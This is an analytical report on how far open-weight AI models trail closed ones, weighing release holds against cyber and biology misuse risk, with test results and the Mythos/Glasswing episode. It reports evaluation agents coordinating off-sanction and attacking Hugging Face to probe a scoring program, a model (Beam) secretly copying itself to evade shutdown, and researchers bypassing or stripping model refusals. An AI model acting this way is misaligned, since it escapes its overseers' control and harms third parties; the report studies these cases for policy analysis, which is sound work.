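Late 2024 is a poor starting point for a trend. Epoch AI's estimate from that time, about a year, predates its current index. In Raschka's figures, which use one scale throughout, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November, almost the same as Llama. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and grew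 afterwards, on both the public and the private tests.

The history of the lead fits a cycle better than a steady decline. Cloutier and colleagues argue that a closed laboratory pulls ahead with a new method, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, and that others then work out the method and catch up. They also find that catching up takes half as long in each era as in the previous one. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of models that work as agents on long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months.

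This is weak evidence that the lag halves with each era. Three eras provide only two comparisons, and in the second, 4.8 months is a little over half of 8.5, while six months is about 70% of it. The result also depends on which model is chosen as the first of an era. But the cycle still matters for an agreement, because a lag measured late in one era may be a poor guide to the lead at the start of the next, when a closed developer has just found something that others do not yet understand.

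Mozilla's fit suggests that the lead is shrinking. The length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months in the fit, against 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, a 4.4-month lag would disappear in about eleven months. That forecast depends heavily on the closed rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports METR's own figure for software engineering since late 2024, a doubling roughly every 4.2 months. If closed models improved at that rate and open-weight models at Mozilla's, the lag would take nearly five years to disappear. The figures may cover different periods, but the forecast is too sensitive to the closed rate to plan around. Mozilla also advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The caption on Mozilla's own chart is more cautious, saying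 "the gap resets every release cycle."

The release lag appears to have moved up and down by a few months since early 2025, and to have narrowed somewhat for cyber capability up to the summer of 2026. A developer planning a hold could reasonably expect three to seven months between its release and an open-weight equivalent, and should not assume that the lag will be shorter next year.

### Why the release lag is not the lead

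A hold shortens the release lag even if the open-weight developer does nothing differently. Suppose a closed developer could deploy a model in January and an open-weight model will match it in August. The lead is seven months, and observers measure a release lag of seven months if the developer releases in January but only three if it holds the model until May. In general, the release lag is *L* − *h*, the lead minus the hold.

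If the developer holds the model until August, the measured lag is zero. If it waits until October, the open-weight model comes out first and the closed developer appears to be two months behind. Closed developers that kept an agreement perfectly would therefore appear in public data to have lost their lead. An official who saw a three-month lag and decided that only three months of restraint were possible would have overlooked the four months of restraint that had already happened.

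The time between the end of training and release should therefore be added to the published lags, and for some models it is long. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the release of Fable 5. They mention these delays to address the possible objection that open-weight models seem to be catching up only because closed developers now spend longer on safety tests. They don't think this explains the trend, since GPT-4's delay in 2023 was even longer.

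Two models are not enough to settle that, because the typical delay may have changed even if the longest did not. The reply also concerns only the trend, not the length of the lead. For up to 148 days after Fable 5's release, only closed developers offered its level of performance. Adding the 114 days gives 262, or between eight and nine months. This probably overestimates the lead, because a developer can't safely deploy a model on the day training ends, the training date is an assumption, and another open-weight model may have passed Fable 5 before Kimi K3.1 Pro did. But it shows that a lead can be much longer than a lag of two or five months suggests.

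The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that one could argue GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, but only by counting from public release dates and ignoring the Mythos models. He also treats an open-weight model's benchmark scores as an upper limit on its quality, because its other qualities are usually worse than the scores suggest.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a fall in the measured lag means that the lead is shrinking. If the lag falls from six months to four, open-weight developers may have become faster, or closed developers may have started waiting two months longer to release their models. Faster open-weight development reduces what an agreement can achieve, while a longer wait may mean that the agreement is working. To distinguish between them, an evaluator would need to know when a closed model first reached a given score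 inside the laboratory. Developers could record those dates and publish them once they were no longer commercially sensitive.

### From months to capability

A lag in months doesn't show how much more the best closed model can do, because that also depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the eight-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models in May 2026 represents almost seven months of progress, although Epoch AI measured a lag of only four. Eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later.

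The two figures measure different things. The four-month lag is how much earlier a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. The seven-month figure estimates how long open-weight models would take to reach the best closed score if they improved at the frontier's pace. The two would be equal if the frontier advanced smoothly, but the first closed model to pass a given score usually passes it by some margin, which makes the four-month lag the shorter one. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scored 153.5, almost two points above Kimi K2.6. The seven-month figure is the relevant one when a developer is about to hold back a model.

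AISI's cyber tests offer a more concrete way to convert the lag into a difference in capability. AISI measures a task's length by the time an expert would need to do it. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, and how long that length takes to double. Dividing the lag by this doubling time gives the number of doublings between the closed and open-weight models. One doubling means that the closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the open-weight model can.

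In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, as Help Net Security reports. The estimated size of the gap depends heavily on which figure is used.

| Measured lag | Gap if task length doubles every 8 months | Gap if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: 6 to 10 months | 0.75 to 1.25 doublings | 1.3 to 2.1 doublings |
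| 2026: 4 to 7 months | 0.5 to 0.9 doublings | 0.85 to 1.5 doublings |

If the doubling time was the same in both years, the gap shrank by about a third, as the lag did. If the doubling time was instead eight months in 2025 and then fell to 4.7 months, the gap grew slightly, from 0.75–1.25 doublings to 0.85–1.5, even though the lag became shorter. The revised estimate also covers 2025, so it is probably the better one for both years, and it implies that the gap shrank. Lyptus's figures give a gap of similar size for 2026. The lag and the doubling time were both 5.7 months, so the closed models could handle hacking tasks about twice as long as the open-weight ones could.

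Newer closed models have exceeded both of AISI's trends. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set, which left it without tasks hard enough to measure them properly. Mythos Preview also finished a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, released later, got no further on the same network than Opus 4.5 did. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

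AISI did not know whether these jumps were a single break from the trend or the start of a faster one, and it warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months does not predict when open-weight models will make the same jumps. Taking the middle of each range, the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. But if a faster trend has cut the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 3.2, then 5.5 months now brings about as much progress as 8 months did in 2025, and the gap in capability has not shrunk.

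## What risk lies in the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model?

The relevant quantity for a hold is *r*, the extra harm that the best closed model would make possible each month. Nobody has measured *r* directly. A closed model that can complete hacking tasks twice as long as any open-weight model can is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Test results from 2026 show a wide gap in the hardest kinds of hacking and a much narrower one in biological knowledge. The risk from either gap depends on the closed model's safeguards and on who the attackers are.

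### Estimating the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The paper is about open-weight releases, where researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For instance, an open-weight model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but much of that information is also on the internet.

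Their steps also work for a closed release. Suppose a developer has a closed model that is unusually good at turning known browser flaws into working attacks.

1. *Threat.* Name the attackers, their resources and their method. Here, a criminal group wants to take over people's computers through their browsers.
2. *Existing risk.* Estimate what the group can already do with ordinary hacking tools and the best open-weight model.
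3. *Existing defences.* Describe what already stands in its way, such as automatic browser updates and software that detects intrusions.
4. *Added risk.* Estimate how much more harm the group could do with an account on the closed developer's service, given the safeguards there.
5. *Ease of defence.* Ask how quickly defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same model to find and repair flaws.
6. *Uncertainty.* State the assumptions, such as how fast the browser's makers will issue repairs.

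When a better open-weight model comes out, some of the added risk becomes existing risk, which a hold can no longer prevent.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also worked through two cases in early 2024. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence of criminals using open-weight models for this. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could adapt open-weight image generators to depict a particular person, and many of these generators ran on a phone. By then, a closed developer could have done little to stop such images by withholding a better image generator.

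The conclusion about software flaws is about 2024 models, and the tests below give reason to revisit it. The framework also has limits that matter for a hold. It does not weigh benefits against risks, so the formula for a hold subtracts *b* separately, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### The gap in hacking

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flaw, has to develop an attack from it, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. In the second test, the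 model attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

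The scores to one decimal place, including the American average, come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes' own text gives Kimi K3's score as 32% and reports the code-execution and network results for Kimi K3 and the American models.

On a general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But the leading closed models gained full control in about half of the cases and Kimi K3 in none, a much larger difference than a three-month lag would suggest. Even the ExploitBench score understates this difference, because it gives models credit for the early stages of attacks they cannot finish. Kimi K3 could still succeed occasionally, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail in all 41 cases about one time in twenty. However, that rate is far below 20 successes in 41.

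A few months of progress can make a large difference on long tasks because a small advantage at each step compounds. Suppose that all 32 steps of an attack are equally hard and that one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at 98.7% of steps will complete about 66% of attacks, while a model that succeeds at 93% of steps will complete about 10%. The real results were similar. The two most reliable closed models completed the network attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in one. Real steps vary in difficulty and models tend to stall at particular ones, so the calculation does not explain where Kimi K3 failed.

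An attacker can partly make up for this by trying repeatedly. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten, ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. In the simulation, failed attempts use up only computing time, because the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. At a well-run company, nine failed intrusions would probably alert someone. Repetition also doesn't help with a step that a model cannot do at all, and full code execution may be such a step for Kimi K3.

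The closed models' advantage therefore probably matters most against well-defended networks and carefully built software. UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once given initial access. A hold on a stronger closed model does little to protect those networks.

The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Both sides have released newer models since July, so the gap in December may be larger or smaller.

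The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. American officials have accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would teach general programming but little about developing attacks. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, but if it is correct, a lag measured on general tests will tend to understate the gap in the skills that a hold is meant to cover.

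### The gap in biology

These results cannot be applied to biology. AISI warns that nothing about other capabilities can be inferred from its cyber tests, and the obstacles to a biological attack are different because an attacker needs materials and practical skill as well as information.

Open-weight models score close to closed ones on written tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, compares 13 open-weight models, including Beam itself, on question sets from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In April 2026, SecureBio had run the same family of tests on a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, with biological content filtering switched off.

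| What the questions cover | Score that exceeds the typical expert's | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Knowledge that few biologists have | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% |

The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because the testers used different graders and, at least for the pathogen questions, different versions of the test. Closed models have also improved since April. But the differences are a few points, compared with 44 on ExploitBench. Even the weakest of the 13 open-weight models scored 48.3% on the pathogen questions, well above the expert level. It is already too late to withhold this kind of knowledge from an attacker who lacks nothing else.

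In a laboratory trial, by contrast, novices with and without AI did not differ significantly in how often they completed the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading closed models of summer 2025, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

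The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. These results make a very large effect unlikely but leave a modest one possible. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique better than text.

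AI helped novices far more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two trials used different tasks, but together they suggest that hands-on work remains the main obstacle for novices.

Hong and colleagues tested closed models, but by April 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5, one of the last models added to the trial, on Epoch AI's general index. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much an open-weight model could help a novice in 2026, but not of how much more the best closed models of that year would help.

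Reflection AI ran a small trial of two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten with each model. Seventeen scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

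That conclusion is stronger than the trial can support. The trial had no group without AI and no laboratory work, and Reflection AI had an interest in finding its own model safe. The median score of zero is reassuring about most novices, but a catastrophe would need only one exceptional person. The participant who scored 56 therefore deserves more attention than the median, though nobody tested whether that person's plan would have worked.

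Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was itself below the company's "High" level of risk in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

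Reflection AI made a similar argument for Beam fifteen months later, comparing it with newer and stronger models. Each developer may have been right that its own release added little. But every release raises the baseline for judging the next one, so small additions can add up to a large one without any developer having to account for it. Comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as people who have only the internet, would show the total.

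Nobody seems to have measured *r* in biology by giving some people the best closed model of 2026 and others the best open-weight one, and comparing what each group could do in a laboratory. There also seems to be no published laboratory trial with trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and may gain more than novices do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so they did not test whether participants could have obtained these themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls misuse evaluation methodologically immature, partly because evaluators often disclose little about how they ran their tests. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but this work is at an early stage.

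Without such trials, closed developers rely on judgement. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic's safeguards reflect evidence that its model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make progress towards known biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.8 remained below Anthropic's threshold for helping experts develop new ones.

### How much of the gap reaches an attacker

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal with an ordinary account could expect less from them than the score of 76.2% indicates. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks.

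Suppose a new hacking capability would cause 100 units of extra harm a month if anyone could download a model that had it, and a closed developer's refusals, monitoring and account bans would prevent 90 of them. Releasing the closed model would then add 10 units a month, so a hold would prevent 10. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would add the other 90. These safeguards make a closed release much safer than an open-weight release of the same capability, so a hold on a well-guarded closed model prevents much less harm than the gap in test scores suggests.

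No source gives a real figure for the share that safeguards prevent, and 90% may be too generous. SecureBio's testers could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals by giving a harmless reason for the request, and the model sometimes refused a task and then completed part of it. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues point out that monitoring is particularly difficult in security work, because a company testing its own software may send the same requests as a criminal. A developer that does not yet know how well its safeguards work has a good reason to hold the model back until it does.

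Open-weight models can refuse requests too. Reflection AI tested 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6%, gpt-oss 61.3%, and none of the others more than 35.9%. A refusal may well stop a careless or casual user, but a determined one can train the model further to remove its refusals, so these figures are little guide to the risk from serious attackers.

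A lack of hardware also keeps some people from running the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in 1.56 terabytes of files (Forkast, 2026), and hardly any individual owns the equipment to run it. But anyone can rent the equipment or use a hosted copy.

Renting machines to run a model can expose an attacker to some monitoring. Kapoor and colleagues note that a company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones its customers use and could work with developers to watch for abuse. A general cloud provider may not know that a customer is running a language model. Cost and the risk of being noticed probably discourage a lone amateur more than an organised group, and a government can buy its own machines.

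Hardware is a smaller obstacle in biology. Beam has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3, but scored one point higher on the pathogen questions. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up about 250 gigabytes and fit on a single server. Giving advice on laboratory work also requires far less computing than carrying out an autonomous attack on a network.

The remaining risk depends on who the attackers are. A novice who cannot break into any network gains a great deal from the first open-weight model that can attack weakly defended ones. A better closed model adds little if that novice is content with easy targets. A professional who can already write working attacks gains less from Kimi K3, which fails at the final stage. That person needs a model that finishes difficult attacks quickly and in large numbers, and in July 2026 only the closed models came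 close to that. The harm that a hold on hacking tools can still prevent therefore comes mostly from skilled attackers. They are fewer, but they choose harder and more valuable targets and are the most likely to get around a closed developer's safeguards.

In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws similar distinctions. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with problems, but still lack practical skill. Organised groups can combine that information with their members' skills and equipment. States may gain less relative to their existing abilities, but even a modest improvement could matter more because they have specialists and advanced laboratories. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.5 tended to discuss concepts freely but withhold practical detail. They thought this would probably limit how much it helped novices, but that it might still be useful to experienced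 people, who need direction more than instructions.

A single estimate of *r* for all attackers would hide these differences. A developer could reasonably decide that releasing a model would add almost nothing to what novices can do, and still withhold it because of what a few experts might do with it.

### Misuse and loss of control

Everything so far concerns misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm with a model and can turn to a downloadable one if a closed one is withheld. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system takes harmful actions that nobody authorised and the people responsible cannot reliably stop it. The availability of a good downloadable model does not make an unreliable system inside a laboratory safer. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly excluded AI takeover scenarios from their framework.

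The break-in at Hugging Face shows the difference. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked the company's real systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The Decoder reported at the time that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

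An agreement about deployment would not have covered any of this, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own evaluation. A long hold might even increase this kind of risk if the developer uses the extra months to run more agents on internal work while few outsiders can study the model.

To reduce the risk, developers would have to agree on how they run models internally. They could keep tests off the open internet, monitor what agents send one another, and give outside evaluators the power to stop a test. These measures can achieve as much with a short lead as with a long one. If an open-weight model matched OpenAI's best tomorrow, OpenAI would still have good reason to keep its agents from attacking other companies.

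Open-weight models can also act without permission. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened human oversight. But in one scenario, when Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could complete the work. It typically acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed, and it did not tell anyone. Because the tools were simulated, the tests do not show that Beam could escape real controls. If an open-weight model did escape its controls on a user's machines, its developer could not switch it off.

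A closed developer can't change that by withholding its own model. But it can control the systems on its own premises, which are usually more capable than any downloadable model and have far more computing power. Few users of open-weight models could run 1,200 agents at once on a model the size of Kimi K3.

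## What can be done with a few months?

A hold can postpone misuse by a few months, so its value depends heavily on what defenders finish in that time. Software makers can repair many flaws in a few months, but replacing the encryption that protects internet traffic takes years, and preparing for an engineered disease probably does too. The best-documented attempt to use such a period is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. The company gave selected defenders access in April 2026, and by the end of August an open-weight model could write attacks about as well as Mythos Preview in one important test.

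### Adapting instead of containing

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it, because nobody can contain it for long. She was replying to people who want to keep models with such capabilities out of circulation indefinitely. They reason that advanced AI could make it far easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new disease, that some people will try, and that existing defences would not reliably stop them. Toner accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion that strict, lasting containment is the only remaining answer.

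Her reason is that a fixed level of capability is harder to control than the frontier. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it, but reaching a level that someone has already reached gets cheaper. To keep terrorists from ever having a model that could help a beginner engineer smallpox, a government would have to watch a few data centres at first, then many companies, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

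Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of it. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling those weapons was feasible only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and it has still taken international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

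Toner's alternative resembles Heim and Pilz's proposal to build defences during the critical period. She calls the time available an "adaptation buffer". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Much of the work Toner suggests doesn't need AI. Operators of power grids and water systems could change their security practices, and governments could plan how to recover from a major cyberattack or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

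The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, so it can be longer than the lead. Suppose tests in January show that a closed model will have a capability by July, and an open-weight model has it the following January. The closed developer's lead is six months, but defenders have twelve if they act on the warning. Better forecasting therefore gives them more time even if nobody withholds a model. Toner also supports limited efforts to delay the spread, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private while open-weight developers catch up.

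She is less confident if AI progress is very fast, because several new threats could then arrive within a few years, perhaps during an economic or political crisis. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She does not extend the argument to loss of control, where humanity has no comparable experience of adapting.

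Toner doesn't estimate how long any of these defences would take. The case for a hold of a few months depends on that.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models. He was responding to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI.

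These dates fit what the company published at the time. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave Mythos Preview to organisations responsible for important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

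About 50 partners joined Project Glasswing at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards. Either those safeguards were nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic accepted weaker ones than it had described.

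If training ended in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, the hold lasted about 114 days. Anthropic announced Glasswing around day 51, so most outside defenders could use the model for only about nine weeks before general release. Anthropic had started scanning open-source software with the model before the announcement.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the hold. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing capacity probably contributed. Anthropic was already limiting some uses of its models that spring, and a model available to 50 partners needs far less hardware than one available to everyone. This evidence is circumstantial. If a shortage did contribute, the head start would be just as useful to defenders, but the episode would be weaker evidence that a company will hold back a model it has the capacity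 to sell.

### How many flaws did defenders repair?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, gives the most detailed figures. Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. The update doesn't give the total number of flaws that partners fixed.

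Anthropic was more specific about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw and rated it this severe | 6,202 |
| Security experts checked the report | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed the flaw and its severity | 1,094 |
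| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers repaired the flaw | 75 |

The 530 are not all among the 1,094, because maintainers had asked to receive some flaws before an expert checked them. About 91% of the 1,752 reports that experts checked described a real flaw, so false alarms were not the main problem. If experts kept confirming flaws at the same rate, the 6,202 reports would yield nearly 3,900 real flaws of this severity. Maintainers had repaired about 14% of the flaws they knew about, or about 2% of the expected 3,900.

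Anthropic expected more repairs soon because most of its reports were still within the 90 days that finders of flaws conventionally wait before publishing them. It also thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledged a shortage of people. Several maintainers said they could not keep up, and some asked for reports to come more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) judged these results more harshly. He pointed out that maintainers had repaired almost nothing, called the data fishy, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The number of repairs was low partly because of timing, as Anthropic said. Schneier's objection about details is stronger for the partners' 10,000 flaws, which outsiders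 could not check, than for the open-source ones, where independent security firms had examined roughly a quarter of the 6,202 reports.

Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, so a lead of several months is ample for a single flaw. The delay comes mainly from the queue of flaws waiting for someone to check, report and repair them. On 22 May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. More money and staff for maintainers could have shortened that queue without changing the length of the hold.

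The repairs also show that the preparation benefit in the formula can build gradually, since attackers can't use a flaw once it has been repaired. But the benefit may come late for a particular system. If a hospital's software has ten serious flaws and its maker repairs nine, an attacker can still use the tenth.

### When did an open-weight model catch up?

The first open-weight model claimed to match Mythos was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 13 June. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws in tests by the security company Semgrep. An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill, and GLM-5.2 had not matched that advance. In late July, Kimi K3 still could not gain full control through any of the 41 browser flaws that UK AISI and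 CAISI used to test it.

Z.ai's next model came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. The weights would therefore have been published around 28 August.

A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. These scores do not show whether GLM-5.3 had also caught up with the leading American models of that summer,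 because they count attempts, whereas the 41 browser flaws in the July assessment were separate targets.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in publicising the danger of open-weight models. GLM-5.3 may also have used memorised solutions to known flaws, as it did in Irregular's tests. But memorisation is unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's results, because GLM-5.3, working with researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

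The match is less clear on a broader measure. Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed cyber frontier had been six to seven months earlier. If those months are counted back from the model's release, that was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits by the end of August, but this does not show that it had matched it at hacking as a whole. Carrying out a long attack on a network, for instance, requires other skills.

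If Anthropic could have made Mythos Preview generally available in mid-February, the lead in writing exploits was about 194 days, or a little over six months. Glasswing's first partners had the model for about 143 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 arrived in less than three. The prediction was about many companies, while defenders needed to know when the first open-weight model would arrive.

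Amodei also said that the hold probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible for the lead over GLM-5.3 in writing exploits, since 114 days is about 59% of it. The claim is harder to check against closed rivals, because they keep most of their internal dates secret. AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in cyber capability for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, the same month as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in this field may have been small by then.

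The end of the hold in June also mattered less for attackers than the release of GLM-5.3 in August. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari reports that the researchers also altered the downloaded weights to weaken the model's refusals, and that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

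The 90 days that maintainers usually get to fix a flaw almost fitted into the period before the weights came out. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 30 May, the deadline was 28 August. For flaws reported later, including any of the 827 that waited longer than a week, maintainers could still have been working within the deadline when attackers got the new model.

Even a timely repair protects only the users who install it. Kumari describes a test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 used public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw, and another known flaw, to build a working exploit. Building it took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. A published repair often gives attackers similar information. Once such models are available, a company that takes a month to install updates may be exposed for most of that month, so defensive work includes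 speeding up installation as well as writing repairs.

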